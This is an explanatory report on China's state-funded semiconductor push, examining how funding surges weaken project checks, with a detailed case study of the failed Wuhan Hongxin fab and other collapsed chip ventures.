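# How urgent state funding affects technical quality and safety: China's chip drive and state-backed AI

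## What is a state capital surge, and how is a chip plant supposed to be checked?

A state capital surge is a large, rapid increase in public funding for a single technology that a government justifies as a matter of national urgency. China's drive to make its own semiconductors, or chips, is a modern example. In 2014 the central government declared that national security depended on the industry and set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund. Provinces, cities and districts added their own money. Some of this funding helped build working manufacturers, such as the memory-chip maker YMTC, but some went to projects that never made a chip, such as Wuhan Hongxin, whose factory was an empty concrete shell by 2021.

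Urgent public money now also goes to artificial intelligence. According to Global Times' *China prioritizes full-chain semiconductor push in new five-year plan* (2026), Beijing's plan for the electronics industry up to 2030 puts chips first among its measures for basic industrial strength and supports AI computing clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips. Whether recipients deliver what they promise depends on who checks their projects and how early those checkers can tell a sound plan from a bad one.

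### Amount, speed and urgency

The amount of money is the easiest part of a surge to measure, though nobody has measured it completely. Shingo Ito's *The Chinese Government's Financial Support for the Semiconductor Industry* adds up the government subsidies reported by 140 listed Chinese companies in the sector. The total rose from 2.65 billion yuan in 2015 to 11.65 billion in 2020 (a dollar bought between six and seven yuan in those years), and the sector's share of all subsidies to companies on the mainland exchanges rose from 2.1 to 5.3 percent. The sample includes makers of solar panels, and the total leaves out state shareholdings and unlisted companies.

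Speed here means the time between a decision to spend and the spending, which is also the time available for checks. A government can pay out a large sum slowly, in milestone payments that are each released only after someone has checked a stated result, or it can hand over a modest sum in a month. In 2020 the pace in China was quick. The Shanghai Stock Exchange received a listing application from SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, on June 1, and SMIC's shares were trading by July 16. Ito also cites a count of newly registered companies with semiconductors in their name, products or stated business, which rose from 6,791 in 2019 to 20,875 in 2020. SMIC was an established manufacturer, so its fast listing is weak evidence of lax checking. The registrations are stronger evidence, because the number of people who can judge a chip company does not triple in a year, although many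 of the new companies presumably never sought public money or meant to build anything.

A government justifies the money by saying it is needed urgently. Without that urgency, a surge is an ordinary stimulus package. Urgency affects checking because an official who asks for three more months of review has to explain what the country loses in that time.

### Why chips became urgent for China

China buys far more chips abroad than it makes at home. Xinhua's *Sales revenue of China's IC industry hits RMB756.23 bln in 2019* (2020) cites customs figures showing $305.55 billion of chip imports in 2019. The South China Morning Post reported $350 billion for 2020 and, in an article by Ben Jiang, $385 billion for 2024, when Chinese companies were stockpiling ahead of new American restrictions. Some of these chips leave the country inside phones and computers, so the import totals overstate China's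 own use.

A better measure is self-sufficiency, the share of domestic demand that domestic production meets. Ito cites an estimate from the research firm IC Insights that China's rate was 15.9 percent in 2020, or 5.9 percent without foreign companies' plants in China. An official roadmap of 2015 had set a target of 49 percent for 2020, and a revised roadmap of February 2018 raised it to 58 percent. The planners seem to have measured the rate more generously than IC Insights did, but by their own figures it had dropped from 41 percent for 2015 to 33 percent for 2016 before they raised the target.

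This dependence became a concrete threat in April 2018, when the US government barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, from any trade in goods covered by American export rules. ZTE had already agreed to pay $1.19 billion over illegal shipments to Iran and North Korea. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), the company then lied about disciplining the staff involved, paid them full bonuses, and admitted this only after American officials asked for the paperwork. US companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 percent of the components in ZTE's products, according to a legal note on JD Supra. The ban lasted about three months, until July 13, the date of the law firm Wiley's alert *Commerce Lifts Ban on ZTE* (2018). On May 28, during the ban, Xi Jinping said, in Ito's translation, that core technologies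 "are not something that can be demanded, bought, or invited."

Huawei, the larger Chinese company in the same trade, came next. In May 2019 Washington put it and 68 affiliates on the Entity List, a list of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. In *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, tightened the licence requirement on goods that foreign factories make with American technology. This made it harder for Huawei to buy chips anywhere. Washington added SMIC to the list in December 2020.

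From 2022 the controls applied to more than named companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced licence requirements for advanced chips bound for China and for the machines that make them, because, it said, China's military used both. The newest rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert, explains that it covers advanced chips for data centres anywhere that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry described the rule in those words.

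The Big Fund and the first self-sufficiency targets came about three years before the ZTE ban, so American sanctions did not start the surge. The sanctions probably did make it much harder for anyone in China to argue for a slower pace. China then launched a second phase of the Big Fund in 2019 and introduced a broad package of tax breaks and easier loans in August 2020.

### Two streams of money

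The central stream of state money is the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. Its investors include the finance ministry, a state development bank and the state tobacco company. It raised about 139 billion yuan at its start and aimed for another 200 billion in 2019. The other stream is cash, land, loans and equity from provinces, cities and districts, whose officials decide separately from the Big Fund. Ito cites an industry estimate that by June 2019 the targets of local chip funds, including those still being planned, added up to more than 700 billion yuan. These targets are not money already raised, but they are about twice the central total, and they do not include free land or loans.

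Because the funding streams are separate, founders turned down by the Big Fund can go to a city, and if that city declines, they can go to another.

Officials also have reasons to compete for projects. Economists have traced this best for economic growth targets. The Stanford SCCEI brief *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy* describes how the central government announces a national target each March, provinces typically set theirs higher, and cities often go higher than their provinces. *Target Setting in Tournaments* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) models this as a contest in which each official's chance of winning the prize, usually understood as promotion, rises with that official's share of total effort. Higher officials use targets to show subordinates how much growth matters, and the targets increase as they pass down the levels of government.

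None of that research is about chips, so applying it to them is an inference, but it fits the complaints of China's own planning agency well. In October 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission criticised localities that had blindly launched chip projects and companies that had entered the industry without experience, technology or talent. Ito reports that its remedies included holding local governments accountable for what they had backed and concentrating projects in fewer places.

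In *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, Fang, Li and Lu used language models to classify a large body of policy documents. They found that central control over industrial policy tightened from 2013, with local governments complying more closely, and that there was industry-wide overcapacity. If these findings hold for chips, the duplication came partly from many localities obeying the same instruction at once, and not only from localities ignoring Beijing. Stronger central direction may not solve the problem. In *Laboratories of Autocracy*, Luo, Wang and Yang (2025) conclude that competition among local officials distorts the way policies spread, but that top-down industrial policies suit local conditions badly and do less for growth. They judge centralisation to be more harmful overall.

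### What a fab does

A fab is a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Its machines lay down a film of material, print a pattern on it, etch part of it away and repeat this over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries a grid of finished chips. The lithography machine, which prints the pattern by projecting light through a patterned mask, is the scarcest tool in a fab. The most advanced type uses extreme ultraviolet light and comes from the Dutch company ASML. Ito notes that SMIC has reportedly been unable to buy one because of American pressure on the Dutch government.

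A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres (billionths of a metre). A smaller number means a more advanced and more difficult process. The number no longer matches any single measurement on the chip, but governments still use it in their rules. China's policy of August 2020 exempts companies from corporate income tax for up to ten years if they make chips at 28 nanometres or below and operate for at least 15 years. The American controls of October 2022 start at 16 or 14 nanometres for logic chips, which do the computing. A company can therefore impress officials with a small number in its business plan well before it has made any chips.

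Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Suppose a chip needs 500 steps, and each step has the same independent chance of leaving it unharmed. The yield is then that chance raised to the power of 500. If the chance is 99.9 percent, about 61 percent of the chips work. If it is 99 percent, fewer than one in a hundred do. Engineers use subtler models of defects, but this arithmetic shows why a fab is so hard to judge by looking at it. Two plants can have the same building and machines, yet one may produce almost no working chips.

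### The checks, in order

The easiest checks can be done before construction starts. A funder can look into whether the founders have run a fab, and whether their degrees and earlier companies are real. This takes a few weeks and can expose the lack of experience and talent that the planning agency complained about in 2020. The lack of technology, its other complaint, can stay hidden until the fab tries to make its first chips. Local governments often invest because a private partner has promised to put in its own money alongside the state's, which is called a matching commitment. The next check is to confirm that the partner's money has arrived before releasing any public money.

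Land and environmental approval follows. Officials establish that the site has enough water and power, and that the plant can treat its acids and toxic gases. They don't assess whether the applicant can run a fab, and the government that grants the approval is often the one that wants the plant. A building survey then confirms that the contractor has delivered what the plans specify, including floors that barely vibrate and a cleanroom with almost no dust. A good contractor can meet those specifications even if the client doesn't know how to make chips.

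The tool supplier's engineers are often the first outsiders with chipmaking expertise to inspect a plant. They check the site before delivery, install the machine and run acceptance tests. But they test only whether that machine works in its room, and their employer has a sale to complete. By this point most of the money has been spent or is under contract, because machines usually cost more than the rest of the plant combined and buyers order them many months ahead.

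No one can tell until this stage whether the project has a process, meaning the exact recipe of temperatures, gases and timings that turns a set of machines into a production line. Engineers run trial wafers through all the steps to find out whether any chips work. Then they raise the yield, the share of chips that work, which can take a year or more. Until the yield is high enough, each sale loses money. The final step is customer qualification. A customer has the fab make chips the customer designed, runs samples at high temperature and raised voltage for weeks (1,000 hours is a common standard), and places a large order only if they survive.

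A project with no manufacturing process can pass the land, building and tool checks without any deception, and fail only after the machines are installed. A funder who waits for decisive evidence will have paid for nearly everything by the time it arrives. The funder therefore has to rely on the early checks, although they are weak, and on withholding whatever money it still can.

### Four words for checking

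Verification is an outsider's check that a claim about a project or product is true. In a chip project, a city's auditors might ask a bank whether the private partner's capital has arrived. The check matters because partners don't always raise the money they promise. Tacoma, a chip company in Nanjing, raised only 250 million of the 2.5 billion yuan it had promised, according to NPR's *A Cautionary Tale For China's Ambitious Chipmakers*.

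Quality assurance is the builder's own routine for checking that work meets its specification. Fab engineers measure the printed lines on sample wafers after each critical step and stop the batch if the widths drift out of range.

Honest reporting means that bad news and accurate figures reach the people who decide on funding. Tacoma failed to do this. In 2017 its founder, Joseph Lee, told visiting journalists that the company had made 200 million yuan in sales, though it had not finished building its manufacturing facilities. NPR does not report what Lee told his funders, but officials in Nanjing could have read his claim in the press.

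Safety practice covers the tests, stopping rules and incident reports that keep a product or process from harming people. A company that makes chips for car brakes stress-tests samples from each design, halts shipments when too many fail, and tells carmakers about failures on the road.

A plant that never made a chip provides evidence about verification, honest reporting, and quality assurance in whatever construction was done. It provides little evidence about product safety, because no customer ever had one of its products.

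## What went wrong at Wuhan Hongxin, and which checks failed?

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (Hongxin) is the best known of the Chinese chip ventures that never made a chip. Its founders planned to spend 128 billion yuan (about $18.5 billion) on a chip factory in Wuhan's Dongxihu district. The company lasted a little over three years.

Most of the inside story comes from 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site. Its reporters Qiu Xiaofen and Su Jianxun interviewed former employees and contractors and read company records for an article published on January 28, 2021. The blog Interconnected, which summarised the article, noted that it soon vanished from the Chinese web. Two English versions survive, Boyd's in *Billion Dollar Heist* and Gan's in *Out of bargaining chips*, and they disagree on some details. 36Kr's witnesses are mostly anonymous, but the outline of their story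 agrees with the South China Morning Post's *China's semiconductors*, whose reporters visited the site, interviewed former staff and read government documents.

### The founders and their promise

In 2017 a man calling himself Cao Shan travelled around China looking for a local government to back a chip plant. According to 36Kr, he failed to find support in Guangzhou, Hefei, Chengdu and Nanjing. His business cards described him as a vice-president of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, or of the New York office of the computer maker Acer. TSMC had no vice-president of that name, and Acer had no New York office. 36Kr's reporters found that his real name was Bao Enbao and that he had only a primary school education. Gan adds that he had borrowed the name Cao Shan from his family's driver.

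Cao then met Long Wei, who had contacts in Dongxihu, and Long brought in Li Xueyan, who had sold liquor and traditional medicine and run a restaurant. None of the three had worked in chips. Li Xueyan's background is also documented outside 36Kr. NPR found her earlier businesses in corporate records, and the largest had a registered capital of 4 million yuan, according to *No experience, no technology, no talent* (2021), an article in the Hong Kong student newspaper The Young Reporter.

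Boyd writes that Cao registered a company called Beijing Guangliang Lantu on November 12, 2017. Four days later, that company and the Dongxihu district government founded Hongxin. The Beijing company promised 1.8 billion yuan for 90 percent of the shares, and the district put in 200 million for the other 10 percent.

The 1.8 billion yuan never arrived. 36Kr reported this, a subcontractor had said so publicly in July 2020, and in March 2021 the South China Morning Post found from corporate records that the commitment was still unmet, more than three years after Hongxin's founding. Even full payment would have given Hongxin only 2 billion yuan of capital, less than 4 percent of what it meant to spend on the first stage alone, so the founders needed somebody else to pay for nearly everything. *China's $18.5 Billion Chip Champ Hopeful Fights for Survival* (2020), from the Chinese business magazine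 Caixin, describes the most likely source, which was national and regional chip funds. Approval by the central planning agency could have opened the way to those funds, but Hongxin needed land permits for its second stage before it could ask for that approval.

The company said it would begin with 14-nanometre chips and move on to 7-nanometre chips, which no company in mainland China was then selling. According to 36Kr, a new chipmaker normally learns on 65-nanometre chips and works down from there. When an employee asked Cao why he wanted to skip those steps, he replied that a 65-nanometre project would be worth 8 billion yuan and a 14-nanometre one 120 billion.

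Accounts of the planned output differ by a factor of several thousand. TechNode's *HSMC promised China's first 7-nm chips. It didn't go well* (2020) quotes a promise on the company's website of 30,000 wafers a month on each of two lines. The China Project's *Wuhan Semiconductor stalls amid China's push to develop domestic chipmakers* (2020) gives the same total, 60,000 pieces a month, by 2024. Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $18.5 Billion Failed Chip Champ* (2021) gives 30,000 chips of each kind a year, and NPR gives 60,000 chips a year. The monthly wafer figures are almost certainly right, because a wafer usually holds hundreds of chips and a plant of the planned size would make 60,000 chips in a few hours.

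### The district's money

The 128 billion yuan was a planned total, with 52 billion for the first stage and 76 billion for the second. Some later accounts describe it differently. NPR calls it debt, Peng writes in *Have HSMC’s hundreds-of-billions chips been fried?* that it vanished, and The China Project's *How China’s would-be silicon savior became a debt-ridden disappointment* reports that Hongxin attracted that much in investment and subsidies. In July 2020 the district reported that 112.3 billion of the 128 billion had not come in.

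The amount that did come in is harder to establish. 36Kr cites city planning documents that put the total at 6.5 billion yuan by January 2019, and Gan counts an additional 8 billion from the district after injections in January and March of that year. TechNode reports that the planning commission put the total at 15.3 billion at the end of 2019 and expected another 8.7 billion in 2020. The 2019 figure fits the district's gap, since 128 billion less 112.3 billion is 15.7 billion.

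These official figures may not all describe cash. If the district had bought billions of yuan of new shares, its stake should have grown, but it stayed at 10 percent. The money could have been loans or subsidies. The figures could also include a planner's estimate of work done. The Young Reporter cites a district document that describes the project as 11 percent complete, and 11 percent of 128 billion yuan is about 14 billion. Gu Wenjun, chief analyst at the Shanghai chip research firm ICwise, told TechNode that Hongxin seemed not to have received as much as it claimed.

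Wang Liyin, who ran a subcontractor called Wuhan Huanyu, described Hongxin's finances as much worse in a July 2020 article, which Asia Financial's *Promise of China’s first 7nm chip tangled in mystery* summarises. Citing people at the general contractor, Wuhan Torch, Wang wrote that the district's 200 million yuan ran out early in construction and that Hongxin was already insolvent in the second half of 2018. His account and 36Kr's can both be true if the district's larger payments in early 2019 were in effect a rescue.

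Hongxin also took money from its own builder. Torch paid a large deposit to win the contract, and on May 30, 2019 it transferred 435 million yuan to Hongxin. 36Kr's sources said that Torch had borrowed about 700 million yuan from banks on Hongxin's behalf, and that Hongxin had promised to cover the interest plus something extra. Hongxin didn't pay, and Torch had to cover 11 million yuan of interest itself. A client with billions in the bank would have had no obvious reason to borrow through its builder. Torch's bankers could see these loans, and the district, as a shareholder, could have asked about them.

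### Chiang Shang-yi and the machine

Cao and Long left the management in May 2019, and Li Xueyan took over as chairwoman. That summer Hongxin hired Chiang Shang-yi, a well-known figure in the industry, as chief executive. He had led research at TSMC and retired in 2013 as its co-chief operating officer. 36Kr reports that Hongxin had offered a dealer in second-hand chip equipment a million yuan to recruit him. Caixin's *Chief Executive Quits Troubled $18.5 Billion Chinese Chip Champ* (2020) cites people who know Chiang as saying he probably hoped to push forward research on advanced packaging, which connects several chips in one unit.

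Other engineers followed Chiang. Two told the South China Morning Post that they had joined mainly because of him, and an anonymous source quoted in the Japanese press said that Hongxin offered people from TSMC up to two and a half times their pay. The staff grew to more than 400. Anyone who couldn't judge a fab could now rely on Chiang's reputation instead of checking the project, although he had arrived after the district put in its first billions and had not examined where the money went.

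Two people familiar with the sale told NPR that Chiang's reputation also got Hongxin a lithography machine from the Dutch supplier ASML. ASML declined to comment. According to 36Kr, ASML sends dozens of people to inspect a prospective buyer's factory and grade its technical ability and drawings. At Hongxin, the inspectors met Chiang's engineers and called them the best team they had seen in mainland China.

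The machine arrived in December 2019, and Hongxin held a ceremony for it on the 22nd, under a banner about serving the nation. On January 20, 2020, the company mortgaged it to Wuhan Rural Commercial Bank for a loan of about 580 million yuan. The mortgage record described it as brand new and unused. Gan writes that nobody told Chiang about the mortgage. Asia Financial gives 581.8 million yuan as the machine's purchase price, but the other reports treat that sum as the size of the loan.

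The district's report of July 2020 said that this was the only machine in China able to make 7-nanometre chips. Caixin's *Wuhan’s Troubled $18.5 Billion Chipmaking Project Isn’t as Special as Local Officials* (2020) found this claim misleading. Hongxin's own list of assets showed a deep ultraviolet machine, a generation behind the extreme ultraviolet type, and an industry source said that SMIC owned around ten such machines. Peng and TechNode write that the machine was good only for 14 nanometres, whereas Caixin's English report says that deep ultraviolet machines can reach 7. Either way, one machine was far from enough for a production line. Gu of ICwise estimated that a fab needs at least two lithography machines and nearly a hundred other tools.

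### The building

The new engineers also found faults in the building. They told 36Kr that its central axis was out of line, its floor was not level and its backup power was too weak. The ceiling was so low that builders had to raise it before the lithography machine could go in. An expert asked to survey the plant said that all of it would be scrap within two years.

36Kr traces these faults to haste. Cao had obtained old factory drawings from a design firm and had them copied. The drawings came from a TSMC plant in Boyd's translation and from SMIC in Gan's version. Torch, the general contractor, had never built a fab and was already facing lawsuits over unpaid debts. The old design could explain why the ceiling was too low for a newer machine, though 36Kr doesn't make that connection.

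No public survey confirms any of this, and engineers who had joined late had some reason to blame their predecessors. Still, an independent inspector with no knowledge of chips can find out within a day that a floor isn't level. Quality assurance should have caught the fault at the drawing stage or when the concrete had set, but the engineers who understood the specification arrived after the company had chosen the drawings and the contractor.

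Officials, builders and reporters disagree on how much of the plant was built. According to district documents from mid-2020, a production building and a research building were complete or nearly complete. A few weeks later, a Chinese newspaper cited by TechNode reported that no building was finished. Caixin's *Idle Cranes, Unfinished Buildings Are All That’s Left in China’s Former Field* (2021) described three buildings at various stages of construction, and the South China Morning Post described bare bricks and exposed steel.

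### The collapse

Builders were already going unpaid months before the ceremony. Wang's company sued Torch and Hongxin, and a Wuhan court barred Hongxin from using 55 acres of its land for three years. Li (2019) reported the freeze that November in *Major Chipmaking Project Suspended by Court Order*, adding that Hongxin had paid 75.3 million yuan a year earlier for 50 years' use of the land. She placed the factory on the frozen plot, but the South China Morning Post and Asia Financial say that the plot was for the second stage. Reports of the sum in dispute range from 34 to 51 million yuan, depending partly on the date. NPR and Peng give the area as 300 acres, perhaps by confusing acres with mu, a Chinese unit about a sixth as large.

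On January 22, 2020, two days after the mortgage, construction workers forced their way into the district government's offices to demand about 50 million yuan in wages before the New Year holiday. Hongxin first agreed to pay 12 million that night, but by four in the morning it was offering 8 million, with the rest to follow. 36Kr reports that a government official was in the room during these talks, so the district knew by then, at the latest, that Hongxin couldn't or wouldn't pay its builders. Yet in April the city still ranked Hongxin first among its key projects under construction.

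Work on the plant had largely stopped in the second half of 2019, according to Caixin, or in December, according to other reports. In spring 2020 the board asked Chiang and his managers for very long development plans, listened to them in silence and told them to write a second draft. Chiang ordered his staff to stop writing. He offered his resignation in June and left in July. He later told the South China Morning Post that his time there had been a nightmare, and that he hadn't known how bad the finances were until the district made them public.

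On July 30, 2020, the district said in a routine report on the local economy that Wuhan Hongxin had a huge funding gap and that work could stop at any moment. The report also pointed to the effect of Covid-19 on the capital market. The pandemic is a poor explanation, because the court order, the unpaid wages and the mortgage all came before Wuhan's lockdown began in late January. After the Chinese press picked up the report, the district deleted it from its website.

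In November 2020 the district took over all of Hongxin's shares and removed Li Xueyan. A contractor told Caixin that officials meant to finish the main buildings by June 2021 and find new investors. But on February 26, 2021, the company told its staff, by then about 240 people, that it had no plans to resume work and asked them to resign with a month's pay. Many employees said that Hongxin had never missed or cut a salary, but The Young Reporter counted about 756 million yuan that it owed to three contractors, most of it to L&K Engineering, which had worked on the cleanrooms.

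### The checks, one by one

| Check, and who could make it | What they could see | What they did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' record: four other cities, 2017 | Cao's pitch | Didn't take the project, for reasons nobody has published | Boyd |
| Founders' record: Dongxihu district | Job titles that TSMC or Acer could have disproved; a partner company four days old | Founded Hongxin with them | Boyd |
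| Matching commitment: the district, as shareholder | 1.8 billion yuan missing from the company's records | Paid its own 200 million, then billions more by 36Kr's account | South China Morning Post, Gan |
| Technical plan: city and province | Newcomers starting at 14 nanometres | Made it a key project; the province left it off its list in May 2020 | Asia Financial |
| Second-stage papers: the national planning system and funds | No completed land purchase or environmental report | Gave no national money | Yang (2020), in *$18.5 Billion Wuhan Chip Plant in Danger of Stalling* |
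| Building quality: Hongxin and its contractor | Floor, ceiling, axis, backup power | Built it anyway; engineers hired later reported the faults | Boyd |
| Buyer's competence: ASML | Chiang's team and the factory drawings | Approved the sale | Boyd, NPR |
| Unpaid bills: a Wuhan court | A subcontractor's claim | Froze land for three years, and three of Torch's bank accounts | Li |
| Borrower's health: Wuhan Rural Commercial Bank | An unused machine, offered a month after delivery | Lent about 580 million yuan against it | Gan |
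| Reporting to the public: the district | The funding gap and the machine's model | Disclosed the gap, overstated the machine, deleted the report | TechNode, Caixin |

The clearest success in the table is the refusal of national money, which kept the Big Fund out of Hongxin and limited the public loss to what local government and local lenders had put in. The application failed over missing land and environmental papers, before any national reviewer had to ask whether Cao had worked at TSMC or whether Hongxin had a process. If the papers had been in order, the project would have gone on to a review, and nobody can know how good that review would have been. Still, a missing document is easy to see and hard to dispute, so an official can refuse an application on that ground without knowing anything about chips.

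The court's order worked for a similar reason. The plaintiff had lost his own money, and the judge needed only contracts and invoices. But the freeze protected only that creditor. Hongxin still took delivery of the machine a few weeks later and borrowed against it, and Peng reports that the district eventually freed the land. The bank also protected itself reasonably well by taking the one asset with a resale value as collateral. The mortgage was on public record, so every other creditor could see that Hongxin was borrowing against its equipment.

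ASML's inspection is the most instructive of the failed checks, though it may not have failed at all. ASML wanted to know whether the engineers could run its machine, and by all accounts they could. It was not ASML's job to check whether the owners had paid in their capital. Outsiders mistook the sale for proof that the whole project was sound.

The worst lapse was the failure to check the private partner's capital, because that check would have been so easy. The district owned a tenth of the company and was listed beside the defaulting partner in the same shareholder records. According to NPR, Hongxin also rented an office in the district government's headquarters. Officials could have withheld the next payment until the partner's 1.8 billion arrived, but 36Kr's account of the payments mentions no such condition. The Young Reporter also cites a 2019 local government report, written while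 the money was still going out, which conceded that the vetting of incoming companies was inadequate and that nobody had reviewed the management. 36Kr mentions officials' envy of a neighbouring district that had attracted YMTC, which may help explain why they paid anyway.

Expert advice on the technical plan was also available. Gu of ICwise told TechNode in September 2020 that the industry had widely questioned the project and that no one believed it would succeed. He was speaking with hindsight, but anyone in the industry could have told the district in 2017 that new chipmakers don't start at 14 nanometres.

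### Fraud, or a real project without money?

36Kr and its translators describe Hongxin as a swindle. Boyd calls it a complete scam, and its false credentials and unpaid capital date from the start. 36Kr's sources also describe money leaving the company through a consulting firm run by Li Xueyan's younger brother. The firm hired engineers from other chipmakers at 150,000 to 300,000 yuan a month to write up their former employers' technology, then sold the documents to Hongxin, which booked the cost as technology licensing. Cao reportedly said he didn't really want to make chips, only to put up a fab and be done with it. Asia Financial reports that by early 2019 he was setting up more chip ventures with state-owned partners in another province.

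The largest item in the case for fraud is 36Kr's estimate that Hongxin should have had about 12.4 billion yuan left. 36Kr reached this figure by adding loans to the 15.3 billion yuan that the city had recorded by the end of 2019, then subtracting construction, salaries and debts to contractors. When the district published its report in July 2020, the company had a little over 10 million. Interconnected says the three founders stole 12.4 billion yuan, but 36Kr's calculation doesn't show this. If the 15.3 billion was partly a planner's estimate and not cash, much of the missing money never existed. 36Kr also assumed that Hongxin had spent little on equipment, but some of the money may have gone to equipment makers as deposits. The district said that Hongxin was procuring more than 300 tools, and a company executive told Caixin that most of the equipment on order never came because of payment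 problems.

Some employees believed Hongxin was a real chip project. One engineer, who had joined in 2019, told the South China Morning Post, "The only thing we lacked was money." He thought the team was good enough to have started production by early 2021 if the investors had found the money for equipment. He had been dealing with suppliers in the United States, Japan and Singapore until September 2020. His view is consistent with ASML's opinion of the team and with the fact that salaries kept arriving through the lockdown.

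His testimony is good evidence about the engineers but weak evidence about the owners, because he never saw the accounts. Neither, it seems, did Chiang, who ran the company. Owners who wanted to keep receiving public money had good reason to hire a competent team and pay it on time. His optimism about the schedule is also hard to accept, since the plant's only lithography machine was mortgaged and unused, and his colleagues considered the building unfit.

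Hongxin's private owners never put in any money, and the company's plan depended on national funds that it was not yet entitled to request. There is strong evidence that the owners deceived the district from the start about who they were and what they would pay. It is still unclear whether they also meant from the start to steal the money, or hoped that a half-built fab and a famous chief executive would bring in enough state funds to finish it. The company's bank records could settle much of this, but nobody has published them.

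No court has settled the question either. The known rulings are civil ones over unpaid bills. In September 2020, a Dongxihu court froze 15 million yuan of Hongxin's property in a suit by a gas-systems contractor. The Young Reporter says that Hongxin and its contractor "were convicted" in the Huanyu case, but that was also a civil suit, and the order looks like a freeze to secure the claim, since Wang was still counting rounds of hearings the following July. No criminal verdict against Cao, Long or Li Xueyan appears to have been published. That is weak evidence of innocence, because the district would have had to expose its own conduct to accuse them. According to 36Kr, as summarised by Interconnected, the officials who took over the company tried to sell what was left of it in Shanghai and elsewhere, and did not investigate.

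## Was Hongxin typical of China's state-backed chip projects?

Hongxin was not typical. Few other chip ventures had founders with invented careers, and most of the fabs that China had built by 2024 were in use. But many of the ventures that collapsed had, like Hongxin, counted on private money that never came.

Tom's Hardware's *Zombie fabs plague China's chipmaking ambitions* lists about a dozen large failed projects and puts their cost to investors at $50 billion to $100 billion. The planned budgets on the list add up to about $70 billion, so the estimate seems to count announced budgets, whether or not the money was spent. Hongxin accounts for $19 billion of that $70 billion, and nearly nine-tenths of its planned funding never arrived.

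### Partners who never paid

According to NPR, Tacoma and Dehuai broke the same promise as Hongxin, to match state money with investment of their own.

Joseph Lee, a Taiwanese entrepreneur, started Tacoma in Nanjing in 2015. He planned a $2.8 billion complex around a fab for 8-inch wafers, an older and smaller size. A person close to the project told Caixin (*Nanjing $2.8 Billion Computer Chip Project Goes Bust*, 2020) that Lee had promised the city he would need no government money because outside investors would pay. At the ribbon-cutting in 2016 he had no outside investors, and the idea was to "look for money as you go." The city eventually put in 384 million yuan, more than the 250 million that Lee raised, which may have come from other investors.

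Lee did have a respected partner, the Israeli chipmaker TowerJazz, which promised to buy up to half of the plant's output. But TowerJazz put in no cash, and Tacoma paid it $30 million for a technology licence, equal to more than half of the city's contribution. An official who saw TowerJazz's name on the project could easily have mistaken it for an investor, much as outsiders misread ASML's sale to Hongxin.

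In 2018, Tacoma's employees were already complaining about unpaid wages on an online forum run by the Nanjing mayor's office. Construction stopped in March 2019, when the plant was, by Lee's account, 90 percent complete, and a court had ordered the company's liquidation by July 2020.

Dehuai is a harder case, because it had much of what Hongxin lacked. Lee co-founded it in 2016 in Huai'an, the city with the smallest economy in Jiangsu province, and sold his stake the same year. Dehuai planned to spend 45 billion yuan on making image sensors, the chips that capture light in cameras. Caixin's *Coronavirus Just the Latest Hurdle to Local Government's Chipmaking Dreams* (2020) reports that the company had licensed patents from the American company ON Semiconductor, hired experienced engineers from SMIC and obtained every production permit it needed from Beijing. But private investors stayed away.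 Huaiyin, a suburban district, put in 2.6 billion yuan, slightly more than its fiscal income that year. By the time the district gave up, Dehuai had spent about 4.5 billion yuan and made only 250 million in sales.

*Bankrupt HiDM is Acquired by Rongxin Semiconductor* (Image Sensors World, January 2022) reported that a private chipmaker had bought Dehuai's assets at auction for 1.666 billion yuan, about 37 percent of what Dehuai had spent. Tom's Hardware calls Dehuai a fraud that never built a fab, and reports arrests. But its list treats Dehuai and HiDM, Dehuai's English abbreviation, as two firms with different budgets in different provinces. The auction price also seems too high for an empty site, so the fraud claim needs a better source.

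A second chip project failed in Huai'an, where Jiangsu Advanced Memory Semiconductor (AMS) planned a 13 billion yuan fab for phase-change memory, which stores data by switching a material between two solid states. AMS had developed its first chips by 2019, but a year later it could no longer pay for equipment or salaries. Gao reports in *China's chip maker Jiangsu Advanced Memory Semiconductor enters bankruptcy and liquidation* that a local court took on the bankruptcy case in July 2023 and that AMS's lithography machine went to auction. Another company then agreed to take over the fab but failed to transfer the money, and the deal ended in 2025.

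### A partner that left and a technology that never came

GlobalFoundries, an American contract chipmaker, had experience, technology and talent when it announced a fab in Chengdu in 2017. It planned to start with old 180- and 130-nanometre processes and then move to a 22-nanometre process it already ran in Dresden. The building was finished in mid-2018. That October the company and the city dropped the first phase. GlobalFoundries (2018) attributed the decision to changed market conditions and talks with potential clients. The fab never made a chip. *GlobalFoundries Abandons Chengdu Wafer Fab* (Geng, 2020) reports that an executive still insisted the factory would not be sold about six months before the company closed it and paid off the last 74 employees.

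Leng's *US semiconductor giant shuts China factory hailed as 'a miracle'* reports that industry experts call the project poorly planned and that the closure had little to do with the rivalry between Washington and Beijing. Estimates of the plant's cost range from $100 million in Leng's article to about $1 billion in Tom's Hardware. Chengdu could have verified all of GlobalFoundries' claims about its technology and still lost the plant, because the problem was demand. Signed customer orders or a penalty for leaving would have protected the city better than a technical review. It is unclear whether the agreement included either.

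Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-backed group that grew out of Tsinghua University, announced more investment than anyone else. *Tsinghua Unigroup*, a profile by the industry association SEMI, lists plans for $24 billion in Wuhan, $30 billion each in Chengdu and Nanjing, and $100 billion in Chongqing. The Wuhan project became YMTC, which makes flash memory, a type of memory that keeps data without power. Unigroup planned a second flash plant in Chengdu but had ordered no equipment for it by December 2020.

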